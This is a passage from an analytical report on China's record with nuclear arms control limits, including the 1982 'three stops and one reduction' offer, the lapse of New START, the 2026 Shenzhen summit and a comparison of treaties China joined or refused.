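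The best explanation for now is that China supports the treaty because doing so doesn't require it to give anything up. Whether it would accept a real ban probably depends on how many warheads it wants and on how American missile defences develop. China could make its support more convincing without waiting for Pakistan, by resuming its reports on civilian plutonium or inviting international inspectors to monitor the breeder blankets. If the reactors are purely civilian, neither step would reduce the number of warheads it could build.

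## Three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia

The test ban and the proposed cut-off treaty would limit China's arsenal indirectly, by restricting what its weapons designers can learn and what its plants can make. Since 2019 the United States has wanted a treaty that directly limits Chinese, American and Russian nuclear weapons. China has refused every time, saying that the two larger powers must cut their arsenals first. It had held this position for decades, and in 1982 it specified how large those cuts should be.

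### The offer of 1982

China's foreign minister, Huang Hua, addressed the UN General Assembly's special session on disarmament on 11 June 1982, less than three weeks before American and Soviet negotiators were due to open talks on strategic weapons. According to the verbatim record of the United Nations (1982), he called on both superpowers to stop testing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons, and to cut their weapons and delivery vehicles of every type by 50 per cent. If they did so, he said, China was "ready to join all other nuclear States" in ending the development and production of nuclear weapons and in reducing them until none were left.

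The plan became known as "three stops and one reduction". *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a book on Chinese strategy, describes it as the first concrete package of nuclear disarmament proposals China brought to the UN, and summarises it as a promise to do the same as the superpowers once they had halved their arsenals. Huang promised less than that, because he committed China to stop production but left the size of its cuts to "an agreed scale and procedure", which the nuclear powers would still have had to negotiate.

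Huang also explained why the largest arsenals should shrink first. The side that is winning an arms race, he said, "would seek to freeze the status quo and maintain its superiority", while the side that is losing tries to catch up. He was talking about the superpowers, one of which wanted a freeze and the other reductions, but his remark is also a clear Chinese statement of why a weaker country would object to a freeze. He also saw no sense in asking strong and weak countries to make equal cuts at the same time.

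Yet his own offer would have left China far behind. Ireland's prime minister told the session that the world had some 40,000 nuclear warheads, and the Philippine delegate said the superpowers had around 50,000. Halving those totals would have left 20,000 to 25,000, while China had a few hundred at most. China would have stopped building while each superpower still had dozens of warheads for every Chinese one, a much wider gap than today's.

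China risked little by making the offer, because the superpowers were very unlikely to accept it and China was already winding down its production of warhead material.

The CIA memorandum *China at the UN* (1982), dated three days before the speech, judged that China wanted to shield its nuclear programme "from any external limitations", and that staying out of arms talks suited it because it could criticise the superpowers while it kept building weapons. The CIA wrongly thought China unlikely to take the lead on proposals at the session, but Huang's conditions fit the rest of its analysis well. The memorandum also mentions that Moscow wanted any nuclear talks to include Britain, France and China, so the Soviet Union was asking for China's participation long before the United States did.

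### How the condition changed

SIPRI estimates that the United States and Russia had about 10,500 warheads between them in January 2026, including retired ones, roughly three quarters fewer than the totals that speakers gave in 1982. The two countries had halved their arsenals long before, but by then China had reworded its condition.

By 2012 China no longer specified a 50 per cent cut. The Moscow Times (2012) quoted the Chinese diplomat Cheng Jingye as saying that the United States and Russia should "continue to make drastic reductions", after which other nuclear powers should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The government's 2025 white paper and Ambassador Shen Jian's speech in Geneva on 23 February 2026 use similar language.

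| Date and speaker | What the two largest powers should do first | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1982, Huang Hua | Stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, and cut them by 50 per cent | China and the others stop development and production, then reduce on an agreed scale |
| 2012, Cheng Jingye | Continue "drastic reductions" that are verifiable and irreversible | Other nuclear powers join negotiations "when conditions are ripe" |
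| 2025, white paper | Continue "drastic and substantive reductions" | Other nuclear powers join negotiations "when conditions are ripe" |
| 2026, Shen Jian | Continue "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding | These cuts "create conditions" for the others to join the disarmament process |

China's condition has become harder to meet because it has shifted from halving arsenals, which anyone can check, to "drastic" reductions and "ripe" conditions, which only Beijing can judge. China also offers less in return. In 1982 it promised to stop building nuclear weapons and then make cuts, and now it speaks only of joining a disarmament process.

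Chinese officials could fairly answer that the superpowers never met the terms China set in 1982. Huang asked them to stop improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons as well as to halve their number, and both are still modernising their forces. Chinese officials could also say that a reduction from 25,000 warheads to 5,000 does not make a country with 300 much safer. But if halving was the wrong threshold, China could have proposed a better one. Instead it dropped the numerical threshold altogether, so no American or Russian cut could oblige it to act.

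### The demand for a three-way treaty

Donald Trump began calling for a nuclear agreement with both Russia and China in 2019, and his administration pushed for one in 2020, as New START approached its original expiry date. China refused and told the other two to keep cutting their arsenals, while Russia replied that if China joined, Britain and France should too. China stayed away when American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, and the American envoy published a photograph of empty seats with Chinese flags in front of them. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) partly blames Trump's demand for his failure to reach a new agreement with Moscow. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigned to keep New START, so he had reason to dislike anything that put the treaty at risk.

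The following month Fu Cong, who ran the arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry, gave a new version of China's condition for joining the talks. He said that China would happily join the next day if the United States came down to its level, and that he knew this would not happen. By 2019 estimates of 3,800 American and 290 Chinese warheads, that would have required an American cut of more than 90 per cent. This was a debating point more than an offer, but it shows how much China's condition could change once it was no longer a fixed number.

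The Biden administration extended New START for five years in early 2021 without China. Washington had by then spent nearly two years asking China to join the talks, but it had never publicly proposed a ceiling for the Chinese arsenal, so China could refuse without saying which limits it would accept. The refusal shows that China did not want to negotiate, but it does not rule out that China would accept some treaties, such as one with an equal ceiling that left it room to grow.

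### Intermediate-range missiles

A narrower demand concerned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, in which China was ahead. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. China was not a party and built a large force of such missiles, which can reach Taiwan and American bases in Japan and Guam. Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of the missiles in China's rocket force would violate the treaty if China joined.

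At the Munich Security Conference in February 2019, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, suggested that China join the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Yang Jiechi, China's most senior diplomat, rejected the idea at the conference, saying that China opposed extending the treaty to other countries. The United States withdrew that August. Its main reason was a Russian missile that it said broke the range limit, but American officials also complained that the treaty restricted the United States and not China.

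This rule was formally equal, but its burden was very unequal. China would have had to destroy most of its land-based missiles, whereas the United States and Russia had given theirs up decades earlier, at least on paper. The Americans could also strike targets at those ranges from ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover. China led in this class of weapon, so it was not being asked to accept second place. As with the 1963 test ban, it rejected an equally worded rule whose burden fell mostly on China.

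The treaty had also protected China, because it barred the United States from stationing missiles of this kind on land in Asia. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), the US Army took its Typhon launcher to the Philippines for exercises in 2024 and to Japan in autumn 2025. The launcher fires Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the treaty would have banned it. The *Monitor* also reports that the Army withdrew the launchers from Japan in November, but that Washington and Manila agreed in February 2026 to increase deployments of advanced American missiles in the Philippines.

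China's Foreign Ministry called the deployment in Japan "a substantive threat to regional strategic security", and the 2025 white paper lists forward-deployed American missiles among its main complaints. China probably could not have saved the treaty by joining, because the dispute between the United States and Russia would have remained. But it now faces missiles that the treaty had kept away without China having to give up anything.

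### One round of talks in 2023

China has been more willing to talk to the United States alone. On 6 November 2023, senior officials from the two countries met in Washington to discuss nuclear arms control, shortly before Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in California. American officials said afterwards that China had not given a substantive reply to their ideas for reducing nuclear risks. There was no second round, and in July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry announced that it had suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

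China's objection over Taiwan may have been a pretext for suspending the talks, which had gone nowhere and might soon have raised awkward questions about its new missile silos. The objection could equally have been sincere. China regards Taiwan as its own territory and often suspends contacts with Washington over it, including military channels after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in 2022. Both explanations imply that Beijing saw the talks as a favour to Washington that it could withdraw to make a point about something else, and that it probably wanted nothing from them itself.

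The link to Taiwan returned in 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that China privately warned that a possible $20 billion arms package for Taiwan might derail Trump's planned April visit to Beijing. Trump and Xi did meet in Beijing in May.

### New START expires

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that the United States and Russia keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. On 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that for true arms control "it's impossible to do something that doesn't include China", because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile". Trump and Xi spoke by phone the same day, and neither government's account of the call mentioned nuclear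 weapons.

The treaty lapsed on 5 February without a replacement. Trump wrote that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The next day, in the speech in which he accused China of secret nuclear tests, DiNanno said a new agreement must cover all Russian nuclear weapons and deal with the "breakout growth" of China's stockpile.

Shen answered that China would not take part in nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage". He also urged Washington to "respond positively" to the Russian proposal, so China was recommending that the other two freeze their deployed forces while it went on enlarging its own. That is consistent with China's view that the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first, and it also suits China very well. For fifteen years, China had benefited from New START's cap on the American missiles that could strike it, without accepting any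 obligations itself.

Shen explained the refusal in more detail in his 23 February speech, quoted in the table above. He said that China's arsenal was "by no means at the same level" as the largest ones, and that Chinese and American nuclear policies and strategic circumstances were totally different. He concluded that asking China to join three-way arms control talks was "not fair, reasonable or realistic".

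American officials had not settled what they were asking for. In January Trump told the New York Times that it would be appropriate for China to be part of a new treaty, but that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". Rubio said a month later that China had to be included. On 17 February Yeaw spoke of multilateral talks on strategic stability, which might include Britain and France. The Arms Control Association noted that DiNanno did not explain where such talks would be held or what each country would gain from them. Kimball saw no sign in early February that Trump's team had offered Beijing talks on arms control or risk reduction since he returned to office.

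The treaty's end may still hurt China. DiNanno mentioned that the United States had reserve warheads that the president could order deployed. SIPRI estimates that the United States has deployed 1,770 of its 3,700 usable warheads, which leaves about 1,930 in storage, three times China's entire arsenal. Not all of these would fit on existing missiles and aircraft, and the United States would aim many at Russia. But each one it deploys makes it easier to threaten China's missiles before they can launch, and gives Chinese planners a reason to build more.

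Russia said on 11 February that it would respect New START's limits as long as the United States did, but neither country is legally required to. Shen's version of the condition requires legally binding cuts, so the end of the treaty took Washington and Moscow further from meeting it.

### The refusal in October and the summit in November

By autumn Trump was saying he was already consulting China and Russia about "denuclearisation". When a reporter asked about this on 16 October, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that China's nuclear forces were of a completely different order of magnitude from those of the United States and Russia. She called it unfair, unreasonable and impossible to require China to join "so-called" disarmament talks at this stage, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report. Her answer was a little firmer than Shen's on 6 February, since she said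 "impossible" where he had said "not realistic", but both limited the refusal to the present stage.

Five weeks later Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the leaders of all three countries. Specialists had advised low expectations. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), published the day before by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, said that success would mean clear orders to start expert talks. Its suggestions included a promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, better crisis communications between Washington and Beijing, and an agreement that the two would warn each other before test-launching ballistic missiles.

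The leaders' joint declaration of 19 November, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined oil products, and the International Criminal Court. The fourth repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and announces three-way talks on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. It does not mention limits on arsenals or set a date or agenda for the talks.

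Bonnie Glaser, an American specialist on China, writes in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* (2026) that the declaration has "no timetable, no targets, and no delegations", but she still calls the nuclear dialogue its most consequential item. She argues that talks on reducing risk are much easier for China than talks on numbers of weapons, because they can cover crisis communication, doctrine and new technologies without constraining anyone's arsenal.

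That distinction helps to explain what Xi left out. He repeated that day that states should eventually ban and destroy all nuclear weapons, but he did not say that the United States and Russia must cut first. China has attached that condition to disarmament since 1982, and the declaration does not commit China to disarm. Xi was also hosting a meeting meant to display the friendship of three great powers, which was a poor time to tell his guests to cut first. The omission is therefore weak evidence that China has dropped the condition.

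The agreement to talk is better evidence of a shift in China's position. The white paper published a year earlier was skeptical even of efforts to reduce risks. It argued that the nuclear powers are so different that there are "no measures to reduce nuclear risks that can be universally applied", and it criticized governments that call for lower risks while stirring up confrontation. Shen repeated the criticism in February. China had mostly resisted three-way formats, but it has now accepted a three-way discussion of risks at the level of heads of state. Any result depends on officials meeting, and they had announced no meeting by early December.

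### What a cut of 2,000 would leave

Trump's comments on the summit gave the most specific account of China's terms since 1982. He told Fox News beforehand that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese had responded by asking whether he would cut his own by 2,000. He said that would be hard to do, but also that a country needs only about ten.

It is not clear that China made this request. The Jerusalem Post's *Deal limiting nuclear weapons with Xi, Vladimir Putin will be hard to reach* (2026) quotes another remark from the same interview that reads like a hypothetical, about what Trump would say if somebody told him to cut 2,000. Chinese officials have not confirmed the figure, and Trump is often careless with numbers. In that interview, for example, he put China's arsenal at 400 to 500 warheads, well below current estimates. Reuters' *Trump says nuclear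 arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* (2026) reports that on the flight home he said it was hard for anyone with 4,000 nuclear weapons to say "we'll give up half".

If the request is real, China has returned to its old figure of about half. A cut of 2,000 warheads is half of Trump's figure of 4,000 and 54 per cent of the 3,700 usable warheads that SIPRI estimates. The table shows what the cut would leave, using SIPRI's figure of 620 Chinese warheads and the Pentagon's projection of 1,000 by 2030.

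| | US warheads | Chinese warheads | US warheads per Chinese warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3,700 | 620 | 6.0 |
| US cuts 2,000, China stops now | 1,700 | 620 | 2.7 |
| US cuts nothing, China reaches 1,000 | 3,700 | 1,000 | 3.7 |
| US cuts 2,000, China reaches 1,000 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 1.7 |

The second row shows the deal Trump described. China would give up about 380 warheads that it may be planning to build, and the United States would give up 2,000 that it already has, or about five for each Chinese one. For the United States, that looks like a bad deal, and a dangerous one unless Russia also made cuts, because Russia would otherwise have 2.6 usable warheads for each American one. China cannot deliver Russian cuts, so the United States could realistically make the reductions Beijing wants only through three-way talks, which Beijing dislikes.

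Under the same row, China would be permanently inferior, with just over a third as many warheads as the United States. If Beijing did propose this, it objects to the present size of the gap but could accept a smaller one, whereas Fu Cong insisted on parity in 2020. That would matter for any agreement on unequal shares, but so far the only evidence for the proposal is one remark by a president who was explaining why he would not accept the deal.

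### The American case

Washington's strongest argument is the speed of the Chinese build-up. Reuters cites an estimate that China had 410 warheads in 2023. The estimate for January 2026 is 620, about 50% more, and no treaty limits the size of China's arsenal. AP's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026) reported that Trump repeated that description the day after the summit. The latest estimates suggest that the build-up slowed in 2025, when China added only about 20 warheads, but outside analysts cannot tell whether this was a pause or a change of plan.

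China does not publish the size of its arsenal or a target for it. It argues that openness about intentions is more useful than openness about numbers, and the white paper calls its nuclear policy the most "stable, consistent and predictable" of any nuclear power. But China's forces could double without any change in policy, and other countries have to plan against those forces. The United States and Russia exchanged detailed data on their missiles for years under New START, so there is precedent for asking China to declare something.

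American planners also worry about facing two large nuclear powers together. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, told the Senate in February that having to respond to China's build-up during a rapid Russian one would harm American security. Unlike Rubio, she saw the Chinese build-up as a reason to keep the limits on Russia. The administration let the limits lapse because China was not included.

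The argument that China is too small to take part also depends on what is counted. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers (missiles and bombers for long-range nuclear attack), and China has an estimated 550, according to Kimball. China has roughly a third fewer launchers than either country and five sixths fewer usable warheads. Mao's claim of an "order of magnitude" difference is right for deployed warheads, slightly exaggerated for total inventories and wrong for launchers. Kimball suggests that the United States and Russia keep their restraints and use them to press China, Britain and France to freeze launchers at present numbers. A freeze would keep China behind in launchers, but it would not stop China from putting more warheads on the launchers it has.

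### The Chinese case

China's argument still rests mainly on the difference in warheads, and it is a good argument against any treaty that treats all three countries alike. A tenth of the American stockpile would be 370 warheads, more than half of China's total. Cutting both stockpiles by the same percentage would leave the ratio unchanged and weaken China's deterrent.

Missile defence makes the size of a country's arsenal matter more. Suppose that a first strike destroyed nine tenths of a country's warheads, and the attacker's defences then stopped half of those fired in reply. These fractions are invented, but the logic does not depend on them. With 290 warheads, China's total in 2019, about 15 would get through. The figure would be 31 with 620 warheads and 50 with 1,000. The United States, starting from 3,700, would land 185. If the defences stopped nine in ten instead, China's 620 warheads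 would deliver about six, and it would need 3,100 to get back to 31.

A cap on warheads with no limit on missile defences would make China's deterrent depend on how well American defences work. New START hardly restricted missile defence, and nobody knows whether the planned Golden Dome system will work well against a large Chinese attack. China cannot wait to find out before building more missiles and warheads, because they take years to produce. Kimball, who wants China to do more for disarmament, accepts that it is expanding its forces to make sure it can retaliate, and thinks a new American–Russian agreement should cover missile defences.

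The same logic undermines China's claim that it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security". If the minimum depends on how good the other side's defences are, no one outside Beijing can see an upper limit to it. Expanding an arsenal in response to a rival's defences is, in practice, taking part in a nuclear arms race, though the white paper says that China has never joined one and never will.

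Beijing also argues that its promise never to use nuclear weapons first makes its arsenal less threatening than its size suggests. Shen told the Geneva conference that disarmament was "not a mere game of numbers", and that a mutual promise would do more to lower risks. If the United States doubted the promise, he added, the nuclear powers could turn it into a treaty. China gave the other four nuclear powers a draft treaty in January 1994, according to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, so the idea is not a recent invention to avoid talks about numbers. That September, China and Russia agreed on mutual no first use. In 1998 China pressed President Clinton for the same, but he agreed only that the two countries would stop aiming nuclear weapons at each other.

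China gives up little by making a promise of this kind. It would lose an all-out nuclear exchange with the United States, so it has no sensible reason to start one, and its conventional forces are strong near its own coast. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its European allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, and would have to give up part of that threat. China's preferred agreement would therefore mainly restrict the United States, just as the American proposal to cap growing arsenals would mainly restrict China, and each government could follow its own proposal without changing its plans.

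A treaty would not make the no-first-use promise verifiable either, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot check when a leader intends to fire them. The best outside evidence for the promise has been that China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, which suits a country that expects to fire only in retaliation. That evidence may weaken, because the white paper mentions improvements in early warning and rapid response, which would let China launch while an attack was still on its way. Launching at that point would be compatible with no first use, but it would require China to keep warheads on missiles in peacetime, and its arsenal would then look much like one that could strike first.

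On balance, China has the stronger argument about a three-way treaty now, since Washington has offered no numbers, no limits on missile defence and no cuts of its own. Its case for refusing smaller steps that would not limit its arsenal is much weaker. It could have held its position on the treaty without ending the bilateral talks in 2024 or keeping even a rough total of its warheads secret. The launch notifications that the Nuclear Threat Initiative suggested are an easy place to begin, since an agreement on them with the United States would not require China to give up any warheads. China already has such an agreement with Russia, and it gave several countries advance notice when it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

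## What the nuclear cases have in common and where they differ

Of the six limits in the table, China refused three, joined or signed two, and supports one that governments have not yet negotiated. The columns follow the four questions: what the limit would freeze, whether China was behind and catching up, how the limit treated the parties on paper, and what China did and gave up.

| Limit | What it would freeze | China's position at the time | Wording | What China did and gave up |
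|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Warhead designs, by ending atmospheric tests | No bomb yet, first test 14 months away | Equal | Refused, and gave up nothing until it stopped atmospheric tests in 1980 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | The list of recognised nuclear-weapon states | Already on the list | Unequal, in China's favour | Refused until 1992, then joined and gave up some freedom to export nuclear technology |
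| Test ban (CTBT), 1996 | Test data and new warhead designs | 45 tests to America's 1,030, with new light warheads probably ready | Equal | Signed but never ratified, and gave up open testing |
| Fissile material cut-off (FMCT), since 1993 | The stock of weapons plutonium | About 3 tonnes to America's 38, with production halted since about 1987 | Equal | Supports it, has declared no moratorium, and has given up nothing for it |
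| Intermediate-range missile ban, 2019 | Ground-launched missiles | Ahead | Equal | Refused, and gave up nothing |
| Three-way warhead limits, since 2019 | The number of warheads | Far behind, but arsenal more than doubled since 2019 | No text proposed | Refused, but agreed in November 2026 to talk about risks |

None of the texts in the table set a lower numerical limit for China than for its rivals. Any forecast of how Beijing would respond to a smaller compute quota therefore has to start from its reasons for accepting or refusing other kinds of limits.

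### Does China refuse every limit that leaves it behind?

American officials have often described China as uninterested in arms control. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* quotes Frank Klotz, a senior nuclear official under President Obama, as saying that China did not seem "the least bit interested" in formal talks on limiting its arsenal. His description fits the refusals of 1963 and of the last seven years. It does not explain why China refused the ban on intermediate-range missiles, a class in which it led. It also does not fit the 1982 offer, under which China would have stopped building nuclear weapons while it was still far behind.

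China's signing of the test ban in 1996 is the main evidence against the idea, and it counts for more because experts from the weapons laboratory and the army thought the ban hurt China more than the other recognised nuclear powers. China had less test data than most of them, as well as fewer experienced designers, weaker computers and less money for checking old warheads. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, writes that the ban locked the Chinese programme at a low technical level, particularly in reliability and new designs. Zhang's account of the light warheads that China had tested by 1996 suggests this is too gloomy, but the gap in test data remains.

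The signature also contradicted an earlier forecast by Johnston, who later attributed the decision to sign to social pressure. He had studied the Chinese position during the talks, using evidence up to autumn 1995, and expected China to cooperate just enough to improve its image. He did not expect it to commit to a ban in 1996 if that would stop it from developing a more flexible arsenal.

China kept its moratorium after many of its hopes for the treaty had failed. It had wanted to work with American laboratories on keeping old warheads reliable, but Congress ruled that out. It had hoped that international pressure would bring India into the treaty, but India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and five months later the US Senate rejected the treaty. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which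 had restricted missile defences. If China had tolerated the ban only while it was convenient, it had several good occasions to resume testing, but it did not openly do so. The American charge that China secretly tested in 2020 would weaken this point if proved, though a small hidden test is much less than a new test series.

China therefore does not refuse every limit that leaves it behind, but it has not ratified this one, so the case does not show whether it would fully bind itself to such a limit.

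### Does it refuse only while it needs something?

A looser version of the same idea is that China refuses a limit while it expects to catch up, or while it lacks something it thinks it needs, and accepts the limit once it has enough. This explanation fits more of the cases in the table than any other. China refused a test ban before its first bomb and signed one after it had light warheads. It shut down plutonium production when it had more than its planned arsenal required. It refuses a cap on warheads now, while it is adding them. It may also have refused the missile ban for this reason, since it wants those missiles for a war over Taiwan.

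China used to consider a small nuclear arsenal enough. Lewis (2004), in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, counted only about 80 operational Chinese warheads, although China had long had the money and skill to build more. He inferred that Chinese leaders thought a small number of warheads would deter a nuclear attack however many the other side had, and that they considered a surprise attack on their missiles a smaller danger than losing control of forces kept on alert. If they believed this, they lost little from a treaty that froze the gap with the United States, because China's security did not depend on the size of that gap.

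The weakness of the explanation is that outsiders usually infer China's needs from whether it signs, assuming that it had enough if it signed and needed more if it refused. For the 1996 test ban there is independent evidence, because Chinese scientists told American visitors three years earlier that they wanted a few more tests, and China then ran them. There is no such evidence for the present build-up, and nobody outside Beijing knows its target.

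China's needs do not explain why it joined the NPT in 1992 rather than 1968, or why it signed the test ban treaty when a moratorium alone would have met those needs.

### Does it object to being named as inferior?

China may accept a rule that leaves it behind if the wording is the same for everyone, but equal wording has not always been enough. The test ban fits this pattern, as does China's support for a cut-off treaty, which the 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office says must be "nondiscriminatory". But China refused the 1963 treaty and the missile ban, which were also worded equally. In 2019 Tong Zhao, then a researcher in Beijing, told the House of Lords International Relations Committee that China might consider the missile ban if it also covered missiles on ships and aircraft, though he doubted that Washington would agree. That change would have shifted part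 of the burden to the United States without making the wording more equal.

Whether China requires equal wording is harder to say. It does not object to unequal obligations that fall on the stronger side, since its own proposals ask the countries with the largest arsenals to cut first. But none of the cases shows how it would respond to a treaty that put it in the lower rank.

A country can resent a lower number on paper without a century of "unequal treaties" behind it, as the American reaction to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) shows. The Chinese scholar Wu describes the episode in a study of American–Soviet negotiations (in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*). The 1972 agreement allowed the United States 1,710 long-range missiles on land and at sea and the Soviet Union 2,347. President Nixon could accept the smaller number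 partly because the agreement was provisional and did not restrict missiles with several independently aimed warheads, a technology in which the Americans were ahead. Even so, Senator Henry Jackson was furious, and he attached an amendment to the Senate's approval requiring future agreements to rest on equality. Two years later President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on 2,400 missiles and bombers each.

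### Does it give way when refusal would isolate it?

China's best-documented experience of isolation came during the test ban talks. Gill and Medeiros describe the pressure on its government in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. In December 1995 it had to oppose a UN resolution urging an end to nuclear tests, and after France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Crowds protested at Chinese embassies in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, whose governments complained about pollution from the Lop Nor test site, and President Jiang Zemin publicly acknowledged their concerns.

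China also risked losing Japanese aid by testing. Japan carried out its threat to suspend grant aid, and some analysts thought that China called off a test in autumn 1995 to avoid losing more. After China's last test, in July 1996, Tokyo also considered freezing its low-interest loans, which made up most of its official funding for China. Once China had stopped testing and signed, the two governments opened talks on a loan package worth about $5.3 billion. Johnston is right that, strictly speaking, nobody paid China to sign, but signing did remove an obstacle to large Japanese loans.

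Isolation also helps explain why China joined the NPT. By the early 1990s most of the developing countries it had claimed to speak for, including Egypt and Vietnam, had already joined, which made it hard for China to keep arguing that the treaty oppressed the Third World.

But China has also held out alone. It rejected the 1963 treaty when it had few relationships to lose, and it still has not declared a halt to making weapons material, which has brought it little visible trouble. Isolation seems to change China's position only when China values the goodwill of the countries pressing it and its refusal is conspicuous.

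Marshall Billingslea, the American envoy who invited China to talks in Vienna in 2020, also said that the United States knew how to win arms races and could "spend the adversary into oblivion". Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, think that such pressure may backfire, because Chinese leaders would find it politically hard to give in. They expect China to find it harder to dismiss talks among all five recognised nuclear powers, since its strategists have long worried about being isolated on disarmament.

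China's choices seem to depend on whether it needs what a treaty would restrict and whether refusing would isolate it. Together, these two factors explain more than either does alone. When China joined the NPT in 1992 and signed the test ban in 1996, it could give up what the treaties restricted, and staying out would have isolated it among the nuclear powers. In 1963 it could not give up testing. Today it apparently wants more warheads, and Russia defends its absence from three-way talks. Declaring a halt in plutonium production would end its isolation on that issue, but China may need the plutonium. Need and isolation together fit all six cases in the table, but this is weak evidence, because a two-part rule is easy to fit to six cases once their outcomes are known.

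### An equal ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention can be used to test the explanations outside the nuclear field. It bans chemical weapons for every member, requires members to destroy any they have, and opens their chemical industries to international inspectors. China signed it the day it opened for signature in January 1993 and ratified it in 1997. Gill and Medeiros count this as the second time, after the test ban, that China agreed to limit its own weapons under a multilateral treaty with verification.

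China reports that it had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, about 25 a year. Of these, 508 were at civilian factories. According to the white paper, no other member has declared as many industrial sites or received as many inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention reveals little about whether China would accept being locked into a smaller position than its rivals, because it requires every member to go to zero. The United States and Russia had the largest declared stockpiles and therefore the most to destroy. China also benefited because the convention obliges Japan to find and destroy the chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China in 1945. China complains in its white paper that Japan has missed four deadlines for doing so.

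The convention is much more informative about inspection. China has accepted 701 visits under it, so its secrecy about its warheads does not reflect a general refusal to admit foreign inspectors. According to *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, Chinese experts agree that verification is an integral part of arms control treaties, but China may refuse inspections as a voluntary gesture of openness even if it accepts them under a binding treaty. The warheads are also a special case, because a country with a few hundred of them depends on hiding where they are, which isn't necessary for chemical plants.

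Still, these visits were to sites that China had declared. The convention also lets any member demand a sudden inspection of any site in another, but no member did so in its first 25 years. China's chemical record therefore does not show how it would react to such a demand. In 1996, it fought hard to make inspections of suspicious sites difficult to order under the test ban.

### Arms control as a form of struggle

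Chinese military writing is more hostile to arms control than China's treaty record suggests. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative army text, describes arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers try to protect their advantages, according to Hiim and Trøan, who followed a decade of Chinese writing on the subject. They found that many strategists saw American proposals as a trap to lock in nuclear superiority, weaken China's deterrent and win the moral high ground. These strategists also thought that agreements between Washington and Moscow might lower the risk of war and hold down military spending, but made it more likely that China would be asked to join.

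McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, writes that leading Chinese army strategists believe Soviet concessions in arms control weakened Moscow and contributed to its decline. He cites no text by them and was arguing for "maximum pressure" on Beijing, so the claim needs some caution.

Wu's study of the American–Soviet talks is a detailed reading of the same history by a Chinese civilian specialist. He lists the concessions of Mikhail Gorbachev, who stopped insisting that British and French missiles count, then agreed to destroy all intermediate-range missiles, and gradually gave up his government's demand to link cuts to limits on American missile defence. Wu also recounts how Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, added on-site inspections to proposals he wanted Moscow to reject, because he knew it would never accept inspections. A reader who takes that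 story as typical will wonder whether an American offer that includes inspections is meant to be rejected.

Wu regards arms control as a struggle, but he does not conclude that China should stay out of it. He writes that conceding too much to get an agreement signed damages a country's security, and that building too many weapons does too, because of the cost and the reaction it provokes. He thought China would probably have to take part in some form of arms control before long, and he wanted it to learn how the bargaining works.

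Li Bin, a physicist and arms control scholar who joined China's test ban delegation in 1996, explains Chinese policy differently. He argues that Americans worry about threats from particular enemies, while Chinese officials worry about "challenges", meaning situations in which China is vulnerable. Falling behind in understanding a technology is one such situation, because a more advanced country could exploit China's ignorance or do harm by accident. Much Chinese weapons research therefore aims to avoid surprise and to gain a say when governments write the rules. If Li is right, China is likely to resist limits on learning more than limits on numbers. Its refusal to sign the partial test ban in 1963 fits that well, but its decision to sign the comprehensive ban in 1996 fits only if its scientists thought they had learned the essentials.

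Tong Zhao told the House of Lords committee that many of his Chinese colleagues thought American and Russian reductions had mainly cleared out old and useless weapons. On the missile ban, they feared that if China backed down once, Washington would demand more the next time. Zhao himself thought that arms control could improve China's security, but said that China's leaders did not agree.

Zhao and Wu have similar views on what would change their minds. UTS (2025) reports that Zhao thinks China promotes no first use because it wants its nuclear peers, above all the United States, to accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side can always retaliate. Wu also wants Washington to accept this. A treaty on warhead numbers alone would not secure that acceptance.

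### From the 1990s to Xi Jinping

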